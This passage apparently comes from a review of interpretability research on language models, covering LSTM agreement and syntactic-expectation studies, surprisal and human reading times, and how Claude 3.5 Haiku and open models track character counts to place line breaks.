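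Lakretz and colleagues consider whether the network and people differ only in degree, with the network handling one long dependency and people handling two but failing on three. They also argue that a lack of training data does not explain the difference, since the network was trained on 80 million words, more than a child hears in the first three years. Long nested sentences are rare both in the training text and in what children hear.

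### Three numbers in one unit

The LSTM architecture does not limit a network to tracking one long dependency at a time. Hewitt and colleagues had proved that a small LSTM can store a stack of open brackets, and remembering whether each of two subjects is singular or plural takes only two bits. In *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) asked what LSTMs would learn from a language where nesting was common.

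Their artificial language had five nouns and five verbs, each with a singular and a plural form, and five neutral words that carried no number. A sentence with three levels had three nouns followed by three verbs, and the verbs agreed with the nouns in reverse order. The researchers could vary the depth of nesting and the number of neutral words independently by changing two probabilities in the grammar. They trained networks on a million words of each version, with at most 32 units per layer.

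In the LSTM trained on the deepest and longest sentences, a single unit, unit 23, carried the grammatical number of three nouns. Ablating it reduced accuracy on several outer verbs to about chance or below when their subjects were singular. Accuracy on the innermost verb never fell as far, apparently because several short-range units also stored the number of the most recent noun.

The unit stores the grammatical number of three nouns in one value by giving each a different scale. For example, the latest noun might move the value up or down by 0.5, the one before it by 0.1, and the first by 0.02. The output layer would then respond mainly to the latest noun, whose verb comes first. For the next verb, the unit has to enlarge the difference made by the second noun. In the measured activity, the unit's values just before each verb were clearly separated by the number of that verb's subject,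 while smaller differences preserved the numbers of nouns whose verbs were still to come.

This code is fragile because even a little noise can erase the smallest differences. The unit handled three levels when two neutral words separated successive nouns and verbs, but with 12 neutral words it failed to keep the first of just two numbers.

The researchers trained six kinds of network, and none learned a rule that worked at every depth of nesting, even though some had a built-in stack. The networks often handled longer gaps than any in training, but not deeper nesting. On sentences nested too deeply, the LSTM did well on the first few verbs and sometimes on the last, but poorly on those in the middle.

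People also have trouble with the middle verb in nested clauses. English speakers tend to accept "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack", although it has three subjects and only two verbs. They seem to forget that another verb is due. The LSTM's errors are only in the verb's form, so they don't show that the network failed to track how many verbs were still to come.

The English and Italian networks probably stored only one long-range number because storing two seldom improves prediction of Wikipedia text. Lakretz, Dehaene and King make this argument and add that larger networks also developed only a few long-range units. Training on next-word prediction seems to prepare a network for the unfinished structures that are common in its training text.

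### A remembered noun or an expected verb

The long-range units store the grammatical number of a subject that the network has already read, and nothing later in the dependency changes the stored value. The circuit can therefore be described as a selective memory.

Other features of the circuit are easier to explain in terms of the verb. The network stores the noun's number separately from its other properties, preserves it until the main verb, and then frees the unit to store another subject's number. The output weights turn the stored value directly into a preference for one verb form. Training shaped these features through their effect on later predictions, so it is reasonable to say that the network stores the number for the verb. This is the second sense of anticipation, and the gate and ablation results together establish it more firmly than the earlier studies did.

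It is more doubtful that the units represent the verb itself. The errors on long nested sentences are evidence against this. A state that represented "a plural verb is due after the embedded clause's own verb" should not make the embedded verb plural. But the main subject's number did influence the embedded verb, as if it were available to whichever verb came next. The LSTM trained on the artificial language did better, since unit 23 made each number available in time for the right verb.

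The sentences used for the ablations can't show whether the units track the number of the subject noun or the number of the verb, because all the subjects were single nouns and so always matched the verb in number. A joined subject such as "the boy and the girl" would distinguish the two, since each noun is singular but the verb is plural. If unit 776 became active after "girl", it would be tracking the verb's number. If it stayed inactive and unit 988 stored a singular, it would be tracking the number of the nouns.

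Unit 1150 is a better candidate for a representation of something still to come. It does not distinguish singular verbs from plural ones, so it does not record the subject's number. It stays active after many different sentence beginnings whose common feature is that the main verb has not yet appeared. This suggests that the unit represents what is coming, but the same activity could equally mean that the network has processed a subject and is still inside the structure that began with it.

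Unit 1150 also does not specify which verb will appear, and there is no sign that it tracks how soon. Lakretz and colleagues compare it to the HOLD register in the augmented transition network, an early kind of parsing program. The program put a phrase in this register without regard to when it would be needed, and retrieved it when the verb arrived. Similarly, unit 1150's activation drops only once the network has read the main verb.

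Some other part of the network must respond before the verb, because the number units' output gates have to open at "cars" for the prediction to be right. This signal would be closer to an expectation that a verb can come next, though it could also be a simple response to any noun that might end a phrase. Lakretz and colleagues examined the connections to the input and forget gates but did not trace what opens the output gates.

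An experiment could also test unit 1150 directly by keeping its activation positive after the main verb. If the network then gave more probability to a second verb, the unit would be influencing which kind of word the network predicts. If only the gates of the number units changed, the unit would instead be helping the number units retain the subject's number.

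## Open clauses, unfilled gaps and garden paths in LSTMs

A noun and its verb share grammatical number, so it is hard to tell a memory of the noun from an expectation about the verb. Other requirements don't have this problem, because the earlier word doesn't resemble what it requires. "As" at the start of a sentence usually means that a main clause must follow, and "what" in "I know what the lion devoured" means that "devoured" must lack an object. If a network's predictions change in the right way several words later, the network has learned something about how the earlier word constrains the rest of the sentence.

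Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, called such requirements obligatory upcoming syntactic events and tested two English LSTMs on them. One was Google's very large model, trained on about 800 million words. The other was the 650-unit Wikipedia LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues found the number units. In 2019, Futrell and colleagues added two small networks trained on the same million words of the Penn Treebank, a collection of text annotated with syntactic trees. One was a recurrent neural network grammar, like those Kuncoro and colleagues tested on agreement, and the other was an ordinary LSTM given the words without the trees.

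### A subordinate clause that needs a main clause

The test for an open clause used sets of four sentences:

| | A main clause follows | The sentence ends |
|---|---|---|
| With "as" | As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office. | As the doctor studied the textbook. |
| Without "as" | The doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office. | The doctor studied the textbook. |

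Comparing the two sentences that contain "as" would show little, because a whole clause nearly always has a higher total surprisal than a full stop. The experiment therefore compared sentences within each column, where the continuation is the same and only the presence of "as" differs.

The licensing effect is the surprisal of the main clause with "as" minus its surprisal without "as". It is negative if "as" makes the clause more expected. The penalty is the same difference for the sentence that ends early. It is positive if the network treats that sentence as unfinished. The interaction is the penalty minus the licensing effect.

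As an invented example, suppose the main clause has a surprisal of 38 bits with "as" and 44 without it, and the ending has a surprisal of 6 bits with "as" and 2 without it. The licensing effect is 38 − 44 = −6 bits, the penalty is 6 − 2 = 4 bits, and the interaction is 4 − (−6) = 10 bits. If these surprisals cover everything after "textbook", "as" multiplies the odds of this main clause relative to an immediate ending by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

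A network might learn that main clauses often follow clauses with "as" without learning that the sentence can't stop before one arrives. The penalty tests for this stricter requirement. Futrell and colleagues wrote 23 sets of sentences and obtained these results in 2019:

| Network | Training text | Main clause more expected after "as" | Penalty for ending without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google LSTM | 800 million words | yes | none found |
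| Wikipedia LSTM | 90 million words | yes | yes |
| Recurrent neural network grammar | 1 million words with trees | yes | yes |
| Small LSTM | the same 1 million words, no trees | yes, but least | none found |

All four networks therefore carried some effect of "as" through the clause, but only two treated the main clause as obligatory. The result for the Google LSTM is less certain than the table suggests. The 2018 paper described a penalty in both large LSTMs that was weaker than the licensing effect. The 2019 analysis, which allowed for more variation between sentences, found no reliable penalty in the Google LSTM (p = 0.9).

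Futrell and colleagues concluded that a network needs either a large amount of text or explicit syntax to represent the requirement fully. The two small networks support the part about syntax. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because the Google LSTM was trained on about nine times as much text as the Wikipedia LSTM. The Google LSTM had also done surprisingly badly on agreement.

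To test how long the expectation lasted, the researchers lengthened the subordinate clause by adding prepositional phrases or relative clauses to "the doctor" and "the textbook". A main clause is just as necessary after a long subordinate clause as after a short one, but in the Wikipedia LSTM the interaction shrank steadily as the added material grew longer and more complex. The expectation persisted most strongly in the grammar network, except when a certain kind of relative clause modified the object. The Google LSTM's results were harder to interpret, and in the 2018 analysis, modifying the object even strengthened its expectation of a main clause.

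### Verbs still due

A surprisal test scores continuations that the experimenter has chosen. In 2018, Futrell and colleagues also had the two large LSTMs generate continuations. After "The author who the editor", a sentence needs two more verb phrases, one for the editor and one for the author. After "The manuscript that the author who the editor", it needs three. The researchers used 20 beginnings of each kind and sampled nine completions of each beginning from each network. They judged by hand whether each completion had the right number of verb phrases, with verbs that agreed with their subjects.

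Both networks usually completed the sentence correctly when it needed two more verb phrases, but neither did so reliably when it needed three. People also find three harder. In unpublished data that the paper cites, they gave nearly 100 per cent correct completions for two and about 40 to 60 per cent for three. The networks did worse than people in both cases. Unlike the nested agreement tests, this one can detect missing verbs as well as wrong verb forms, but the published score combines the two errors.

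The network sampled one word at a time, adding each to the input for the next. It could therefore complete the sentence correctly without having planned both verbs at "editor". It needed only to keep enough information to make a further verb likely once the relative clause had ended.

The Japanese word "shika" ("only") requires a negative verb later in the same clause. A character-based LSTM trained on Japanese Wikipedia generally learned to predict a negative verb after "shika" in simple sentences, but in sentences with two clauses it often predicted the negative in the wrong clause. When "shika" belonged to the embedded clause but that clause's verb was affirmative, the LSTM predicted a negative main verb instead. In some sentences with "shika" in the main clause, it predicted the negative on the embedded verb, which comes first in Japanese. The Italian network made a comparable error when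 the main subject's number influenced its prediction for the embedded verb. Both networks retained information for a later verb but didn't reliably track which verb it applied to.

### An object that should be missing

In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "devoured" the gap. Nothing in the text marks the gap, so a network has to learn that an object the verb normally requires will be absent. Elman's network had shown a simple version of this ability when it predicted a verb instead of a second object after "boys who Mary chases".

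Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, tested the two large LSTMs with another four-way design:

| | Object present | Object missing |
|---|---|---|
| With "that" | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | I know that the lion devoured at sunrise. (ungrammatical) |
| With "what" | I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. (ungrammatical) | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise. |

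"What" should raise surprisal if the object is present and lower it if the object is missing. The licensing interaction is the change in surprisal when the object is present minus the change when it is missing. The researchers measured it at "at sunrise", which all four sentences share, and also over everything from the object's position to the end of the clause. The longer measurement is useful because "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle" could still become grammatical, for example by continuing with "with", so a network that expects a gap need not have high surprisal at any single word.

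Both LSTMs showed the interaction for missing subjects, objects and indirect objects. In a model that counted sequences of five words, the interaction was exactly zero. Lengthening the subject between "what" and the gap by up to 12 words had no consistent effect in the Google LSTM and a very small one in the Wikipedia LSTM.

The expectation also weakened once a gap had satisfied it. In "I know what devoured at sunrise", "what" already accounts for the missing subject, so the object should be present. In both networks, the expectation of a missing object was significantly weaker in such sentences than when the subject was present. A network that had learned only that "what" makes missing phrases more likely would not show this difference.

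Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019), in *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?*, found a typical interaction of about 4 bits in simple sentences. They then added up to four clauses between filler and gap, as in "I know who the gardener reported the butler said you insulted". The interaction didn't weaken significantly in the Google LSTM, while in the Wikipedia LSTM it shrank but remained.

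They then tested whether the expectation stayed within the right part of the sentence. In "The fact that the mayor knows who the criminal shot", "who" fills the gap after "shot". If the sentence instead continues "shot the teller shocked", "who" can't fill a gap after "shocked", because that verb belongs to the main clause. The interaction was much smaller there in both networks. They were more precise than the Japanese LSTM, which often carried its expectation of a negative verb from one clause to another.

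### Places where a gap can't occur

Some structures, called islands, can't contain a gap that belongs to a filler outside them. For example, "I know what Alex said that your friend devoured" is acceptable, but replacing "that" with "whether" makes it ungrammatical. Across the two studies, the researchers tested seven kinds of island and counted an island as learned if the licensing interaction was significantly smaller inside it than in a comparable position elsewhere. Each example below continues from "I know", and "(gap)" marks the missing phrase.

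| Island | Ungrammatical example | Google LSTM | Wikipedia LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Whether" clause | who Alex said whether your friend insulted (gap) | learned | learned |
| Adverbial clause | what the patron got mad after the librarian placed (gap) | learned | learned |
| Relative clause | who the family bought the painting that depicted (gap) | learned | learned |
| Half of a pair joined by "and" | what the man bought the painting and (gap) | partly | learned |
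| Modifier before a noun | what color you bought (gap) car | learned | learned |
| Phrase inside a subject | who the painting by (gap) fetched a high price | not learned | learned |
| Clause used as a subject | who for the seniors to defeat (gap) will be trivial | not learned | not learned |

The Google LSTM thus scores five out of seven, if partial learning counts, and the Wikipedia LSTM scores six. The six is generous, because in the 2018 experiment the Wikipedia LSTM also expected gaps less in "the family bought the painting by (gap)", where English allows them. It had apparently learned to avoid gaps after such prepositions in general, although the constraint bans them only in subjects, not in objects.

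Chowdhury and Zamparelli argued in 2018 that networks respond to complex structure and word order, and haven't learned islands as such. Wilcox and colleagues replied that a "whether" clause is no more complex than a "that" clause, yet it reduced the networks' expectation of a gap. The later study added a control with gendered pronouns. After "The actress said whether they insulted", "her" should still be more likely than "his", because islands don't restrict pronouns. None of the six islands tested weakened the networks' preference for the matching pronoun, so the islands hadn't blocked all information from earlier in the sentence.

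The control is useful but not decisive, since a model may need much less syntax to favor "her" than to predict a gap. Futrell and colleagues found that in "The lumberjack who is related to the hairdresser cut herself", "hairdresser" lowered the Google LSTM's surprisal at "herself", although it is in the wrong position to be the antecedent. A loose association between nouns and pronouns of the same gender could easily persist across an island that disrupts a more exact dependency.

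Islands also offer a way to distinguish storing the need for a gap from predicting one. In "I know what your friend who only just arrived gave to Sam", the relative clause "who only just arrived" is an island, so it can't contain the gap for "what", but the gap is still due after "gave". A network should therefore stop predicting the gap inside the relative clause and resume afterwards. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* reports evidence for both behaviours. Relative clauses mostly reduced the expectation of a gap inside them, and the expectation persisted after long subjects, some of which included a relative clause. *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (2019) measures only the words just after a potential gap, because a filler can still affect predictions once the island has ended.

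This is good evidence that the state can hold a requirement while that requirement has little effect on the model's next-word prediction. But the evidence comes from different sets of sentences. A stronger test would measure the expectation of a gap at both points in the same sentence.

### Garden paths

The beginning of a garden-path sentence favours an interpretation that a later word rules out. In "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet", "brought" at first looks like the main verb. "Tripped" reveals that it is the main verb itself and that someone brought the woman the sandwich. Adding "who was" before "brought" removes the ambiguity. The garden-path effect is the surprisal of "tripped" without these words minus its surprisal with them.

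"The woman" needs a main verb, and a network that treats "brought" as that verb gives a low probability to a second one, such as "tripped". A higher probability for "tripped" when "who was" is added therefore shows that, without those words, the network treated the need for a main verb as met too early. Futrell and colleagues tested 29 sets of sentences and found this effect in all four networks, though the difference was only 0.3 bits in the small LSTM. The largest difference was 3.6 bits, which means that "tripped" was about 12 times more likely with "who was" than without.

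They also tested a second kind of garden path, "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle". Here "the vet" looks like the object of "scratched" but turns out to be the subject of "took off". A comma after "scratched" prevents the mistake. The comma should make no difference if "scratched" is replaced with "struggled", which can't take an object. All four networks gave "took off" a lower probability without the comma, but only in the two large LSTMs was this effect smaller after verbs like "struggled".

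| Network | Effect for "brought … tripped" | Used whether the verb takes an object | Effect shrank with a longer ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small LSTM | 0.3 bits | no | yes |
| Google LSTM | 1.9 bits | yes | no |
| Recurrent neural network grammar | 2.8 bits | no | no |
| Wikipedia LSTM | 3.6 bits | yes | yes |

The grammar network had learned from syntactic trees but did not use information about which verbs take objects. Its million words of training text may have contained too few examples of individual verbs for it to learn this. Even the large LSTMs used clues from verbs imperfectly. In "The woman given the sandwich", "given" can't be the main verb, whereas "brought" could be in the same position, so a following "tripped" should cause no garden path. The garden-path effect was smaller with "given" than with "brought" in the two large LSTMs and the grammar network, but it did not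 disappear.

The last column of the table comes from sentences such as "As the author wrote the book describing Babylon in ancient times grew". The ambiguity lasts from "the book" to "grew". In the short version, the description of Babylon comes earlier, after "author", so that "As" and "grew" are equally far apart in both versions. People usually have more trouble when the ambiguity lasts longer, as if they had become more committed to the wrong interpretation. None of the networks showed this pattern, and in two of them the longer ambiguity significantly reduced the garden-path effect.

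Futrell and colleagues take the reduction as a sign that the network gradually loses information about the syntactic state. The effect is a difference between two surprisals, so it could shrink in two ways. The network might have come to represent "the book" less strongly as an object. Or, in the version with a comma, it might have partly lost the information that "the book" was a subject still needing a verb, which would make "grew" more surprising there too.

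### How committed is the expectation?

A network can show a garden-path effect while still giving some weight to the right interpretation. Suppose that "tripped" is impossible if "brought" is the main verb and that, given a relative clause, it is equally probable in the ambiguous and unambiguous versions. The garden-path effect is then −log₂ of the weight the network gives to the right interpretation in the ambiguous version. An effect of 3.6 bits would correspond to a weight of 8 per cent, 2.8 bits to 14 per cent and 1.9 bits to 27 per cent.

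These figures are illustrations, not measurements of what the networks represent. By the same calculation, the small LSTM's 0.3 bits would mean that it gave the right interpretation a weight of 81 per cent, but more probably it assigned a low probability to a main verb in both versions. The grammar network's weighting is explicit, because Futrell and colleagues kept up to ten candidate parses at each word and combined their probabilities. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) cites evidence that ordinary language models can also maintain several parses at once. "Committed" is therefore too strong if it means that the network has discarded every alternative.

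### The limits of surprisal evidence

As with agreement, a difference in surprisal after "As the doctor studied the textbook" shows that the LSTM's state carried some trace of "as" through the clause, but it doesn't show which units held that trace or in what form. The state might contain a record that "as" had appeared, which the output weights turned into a prediction only at the end of the clause. Or it might contain a signal that a main clause was due, shared with sentences that begin with "when" or "although". Either could produce the same surprisals.

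A missing effect is also hard to interpret. The Google LSTM showed no reliable penalty when the sentence ended too early, but it predicted a main clause more strongly after "as". Its state must have held some information about "as" at that point, which a test that used only the full stop would have missed.

A fall in surprisal after the right kind of word also doesn't prove that the network has learned the grammatical rule. "Ever" normally needs a negative word such as "no" in a suitable position earlier in the sentence. In "The bill that no senator likes has ever found any support", "no" is in the wrong position, but it still lowered the surprisal of "ever" in both large LSTMs in the 2018 experiments. Researchers need control sentences like this one, with "no" in the wrong position, to detect the error.

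The Wikipedia LSTM penalises a missing main clause and contains unit 1150, which stays active until the main verb. Setting that unit to zero during a subordinate clause introduced by "as" would show whether the penalty depends on it. Comparing the LSTM's states after "as", "when" and "although" could show whether they share a signal that a main clause is still to come.

### Surprisal and human reading times

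Researchers also use surprisal to predict how long people take to read a word. According to surprisal theory, each additional bit of surprisal slows the reader by the same amount, whatever made the word unexpected. Garden paths are a demanding test of this because, under an alternative theory, readers need extra time to go back and repair their interpretation.

van Schijndel and Linzen (2018), in *Modeling garden path effects without explicit hierarchical syntax*, compared three LSTMs with three models based on explicit grammars. All six correctly predicted that people would slow down at the word that resolves the ambiguity, and the Wikipedia LSTM did about as well as the best grammar-based model. But all of them predicted too small a slowdown. For sentences like "Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset", they predicted 4 to 10 milliseconds per word, while people had slowed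 by 64.

In a larger study, van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, estimated the cost of surprisal from unambiguous sentences in the same reading experiments. Each bit added about 2 milliseconds in total, spread over the following words. The average garden-path effects in people were:

- 15 milliseconds for sentences like "The employees understood the contract would be changed"
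- 28 milliseconds for the sentences with "phoned the instructor"
- 22 milliseconds for reduced relative clauses, as in "brought … tripped"

The LSTMs again predicted much smaller effects. They also predicted more difficulty for "understood the contract" than for "phoned the instructor", the reverse of the human order. Assuming a larger slowdown per bit of surprisal would enlarge the predicted effects but not correct their order. An LSTM trained on soap-opera dialogue made very similar predictions, so the problem didn't come from the unusually complex sentences in Wikipedia.

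*Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) considers two possible reasons why LSTM surprisal underestimates the difficulty of garden paths. Surprisal may be insufficient to explain that difficulty, or the LSTMs' probabilities may differ from people's expectations in some important way. The paper tested whether people give more weight than networks do to the predictability of syntax, as opposed to particular words, but surprisal still underestimated the difficulty when the two were measured separately.

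Another possible difference is that people may consider fewer interpretations at once than language models do. Timkey and colleagues tested this with recurrent neural network grammars, varying the number of parses from one to 1,000. The predicted garden-path effects grew with fewer parses but remained far too small, even when the researchers removed every parse consistent with the right interpretation. This suggests that people use an additional process, such as reanalysis. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) also argues that the difficulty comes mainly from revising beliefs about sentence structure, beyond the surprise of a particular word.

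The mismatch with human reading times is therefore weak evidence against syntactic expectations in LSTMs. An LSTM's surprisal at "tripped" measures how unlikely the word was, but a person's reading time may also include time spent finding a new interpretation. An LSTM has no counterpart to this extra time, because it performs the same sequence of calculations for every word.

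## How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to end a line

The line-length cell that Karpathy and colleagues found could have been tracking either the characters already in a line or those still to come, because the lines of their novel all had about the same width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines line breaking in text of many widths, where one count doesn't determine the other. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transformer built by their employer, Anthropic. Haiku is an older model, from 2024, so its successors may work differently.

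The researchers stripped the line breaks from varied prose and rewrapped it at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

Counting characters is harder for Haiku than for a character LSTM, which can update its count at each step. Haiku reads tokens, which are often whole words, and receives each one as an arbitrary number. The input doesn't show that "called" has six letters, so the model has to learn the length of each token in its vocabulary.

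### Room for "tin" but not for "aluminum"

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the task with two passages wrapped at 50 characters. The last line of one is "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the other has 50 in place of 13. The correct next word is "aluminum" in the first and "tin" in the second.

| | Element 13 | Element 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in the line so far | 42 | 42 |
| Room left | 8 | 8 |
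| Next word, with its space | 9 | 4 |
| Length of the line with that word | 51 | 46 |
| Correct next token | newline | "tin" |

The position in the line is the same in both cases, so only the length of the next word decides between them.

To trace the calculation, the researchers broke Haiku's activations down into features. A feature is a direction in the activations that a separately trained network has picked out, and only a few of its millions of features are active on any one token. On the aluminum prompt, the features that led to the newline formed four steps:

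1. Count the characters since the last newline.
2. Infer the line width from earlier lines.
3. Estimate the room left from the count and the width.
4. Compare the room left with the length of the predicted next word.

### Ten features along a curve

A transformer passes each token's vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. After Haiku's first two layers, a linear probe could predict the character count very accurately (R² = 0.985). Even so, Haiku's representation of the count is more complicated than a single direction along which the value grows as the line gets longer.

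Ten features respond to the character count, each over its own range. Two of them were active on "called", one that usually responds at about 35 to 55 characters and one at about 45 to 65. The ranges overlap and get wider at higher counts, so the model represents the count less precisely in long lines.

Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Principal component analysis, the method Elman had used on his network's states, showed that six directions captured 95 per cent of the variation among these averages. The 150 averages form a twisting curve in those six dimensions, and the curve looks like a helix in the first three. The ten features mark points along the curve, and mixtures of two or three neighbouring features represent the counts in between.

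Placing the counts on a straight line would make neighbouring ones hard to tell apart, because 150 well-separated points would need some very long vectors. It would also make the count hard to compare with the width. Attention compares two vectors by their dot product, which for numbers on a straight line is ordinary multiplication. With a width of 50, a count of 42 gives 2,100 and a count of 60 gives 3,000, so nothing marks the point where the count reaches the width.

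On a circle, the comparison works. If the count is a point at angle a and the width a point at angle b, their dot product is

cos a × cos b + sin a × sin b = cos(a − b)

The dot product of two points on a circle is largest when their angles match. Rotating one of the points first moves the peak, for example to where the character count is five less than the line width. Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, and its extra twists help separate neighbouring counts, but the comparison relies on the same kind of rotation.

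The count is still approximate after the first two layers. A probe trained at that point to pick the exact count out of 150 possibilities had a typical error (root mean square) of about five characters. Later layers make the representation more precise.

### Building the count from the last newline

Each transformer layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Five heads in Haiku's first layer produce most of the count (R² = 0.93), and including six more from the first two layers raises R² to 0.97.

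One of these heads attends to the last newline for about the first four tokens of a line. While it does, it pushes the count towards 5 to 20 characters and away from 30 to 80, because three or four tokens rarely take up more than 20 characters. Further into the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens and defaults to an estimate of about 40 characters, or eight tokens of about five characters each. It lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long.

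The other heads do much the same at different distances from the newline. Each gives a rough estimate based on the number of tokens and a typical token length, and the sum is much more accurate than any single estimate.

### Comparing the count with the width

Haiku uses a separate set of features to represent the width of a line at the newline that ends it. The widths of earlier lines only narrow down the maximum width. The first line of the aluminum prompt has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the maximum is between 49 and 52. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how Haiku combines the widths of several lines, or how close its estimate is to the best possible one.

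At a newline, Haiku has features for how much room was left on the line. These are useful immediately, because if the line ended well short of the limit, the next word must have been too long to fit. The line width itself is useful mainly later, when the next line fills up.

Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare the number of characters in the current line with the line width. Before a head acts, the directions for count and width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine of at most 0.25. The head's query and key weights rotate them so that each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, with a cosine of about 1. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier newline as the line approaches its limit. The same rotation works for any width because the alignment depends on the difference between the two numbers.

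A single attention head isn't enough to determine how many characters are left in the line, since one head produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 left. Haiku uses about three heads at a time, each with a different offset and most sensitive over a different range. Their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter.

The result represents the number of characters remaining in the line. Because line widths varied, it can't just be the character count in another form, as the line-length cell's value could. It describes where the line will end, but the model derives it entirely from text it has already read.

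### A word that has not appeared

About a third of the way through Haiku's layers, the estimate of the space left on the line does not depend on the next word. Later features combine this estimate with information about the next word. On the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Its two largest inputs are a feature that promotes "aluminum" and one that signals the approaching line limit. Other features suppress the newline when the next word will just fit.

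In its late layers, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next token in almost perpendicular directions. These can be drawn as the two axes of a graph. With 8 characters left, "aluminum" is at (8, 9) and "tin" is at (8, 4), counting the space before each word. A newline is correct when the token is longer than the space left. A straight line on the graph separates the tokens that fit from those that don't, so the model needs only a weighted sum of the two values to decide.

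Gurnee and colleagues used averages to find this boundary in three dimensions, then tested it on individual tokens. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning that 91 per cent of the time it ranked a random place where a newline belonged above a random place where none did. The test used the length of the actual next token, so some of the errors may come from places where Haiku predicted a different token.

An ideal predictor would consider every possible next word. If "aluminum" had a probability of 0.7 and "tin" 0.3, and only "tin" fit on the line, the newline should get a probability of 0.7. To test whether Haiku does this, the researchers compared its predictions at line ends with its predictions for the same text without line breaks. The two differed too much to be explained by simply moving the probability of words that don't fit to the newline. Haiku seems to rely mainly on the length of the most likely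 word. How it handles several plausible words of different lengths, or words made of several tokens, remains unknown.

### Ablations, edits and "@@"

In an early layer, the researchers zeroed out the directions that represent the character count and, for comparison, removed the same number of random directions. Zeroing out the character-count directions raised the loss sharply where the next token was a newline and hardly changed it elsewhere. Ablating the two main directions for the space left on the line also affected newlines almost exclusively. This selectivity makes general damage to the model an unlikely explanation.

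They also edited the count directly. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average for some other count:

new vector = old vector − average(42) + average(other count)

The researchers made this change at the last two tokens in three early layers, and adjusted the count at "also" to match. Editing only the six main dimensions changed whether Haiku broke the line. Editing the estimate of the remaining space also changed the probability of a newline. The edits are stronger evidence than the ablations because they show that the model responds to the particular value of the count, but the researchers demonstrated them on only one prompt.

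In their third test, the researchers used the mechanism to predict a mistake. In a format programmers use to record code changes, "@@" marks the start of a passage, so it makes sense to count characters from there. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@". When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length, these heads attended to it even though the text was ordinary prose, and the model failed to predict the newline.

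They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most pairs lowered the probability of a newline somewhat from 0.79 but left it as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, such as ">>" and "}}", and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. "@@" also misled Haiku when they explicitly asked it to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

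### Line breaks in open models

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat these tests on it, but several groups have looked for the same mechanism in open models. T-Tech's web report *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) used 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. It measured how often each model's top prediction was a newline where one belonged, and how well a linear probe could read the character count.

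| Model | Newline accuracy | Best probe R² | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 |

The largest GPT-2 placed 19.7 per cent of newlines correctly, far less than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size does not explain the differences between models. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more. Having a count that a probe can read is not enough to place newlines well either, since the probe worked slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, which placed far more newlines correctly.

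T-Tech found curves like Haiku's in most of the models. But the probes never worked best in the first two layers, where Haiku's count was already accurate. Three dimensions usually held more than 90 per cent of the variation, whereas in Haiku six dimensions held 95 per cent. The evidence is only correlational, and because every line had the same width, it can't separate the count from the room left on the line, a limitation it shares with the 2015 study.

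In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) added a causal test on the open model Llama-3.1-8B. They too found a helix, clearest at layer 5, with three dimensions accounting for 96.8 per cent of the variation. Removing those dimensions greatly increased line-breaking errors at every width tested, while removing three random ones had almost no effect.

Despite the neat geometry, Llama's line breaks were imprecise. On widths up to 300 characters, its first predicted break missed the target by 13.5 characters on average, and by 32.9 when it had seen only one to three earlier lines. Todd and colleagues then fine-tuned the model solely to bring its count closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the correct next tokens. This reduced the average error to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on line breaks.

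Yet copying the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the improvement must have come from other changes that the fine-tuning made. The count is necessary for good line breaking in Llama, but how cleanly the model represents it is apparently not what limits performance.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, identified a related mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in tasks without line breaks. They prompted the model to write sentences of a set number of words and found three attention heads in one layer that respond at successive stages as the end of the sentence approaches. When they gave it two random strings of equal length followed by a third, the model predicted that the third would end at the same length.

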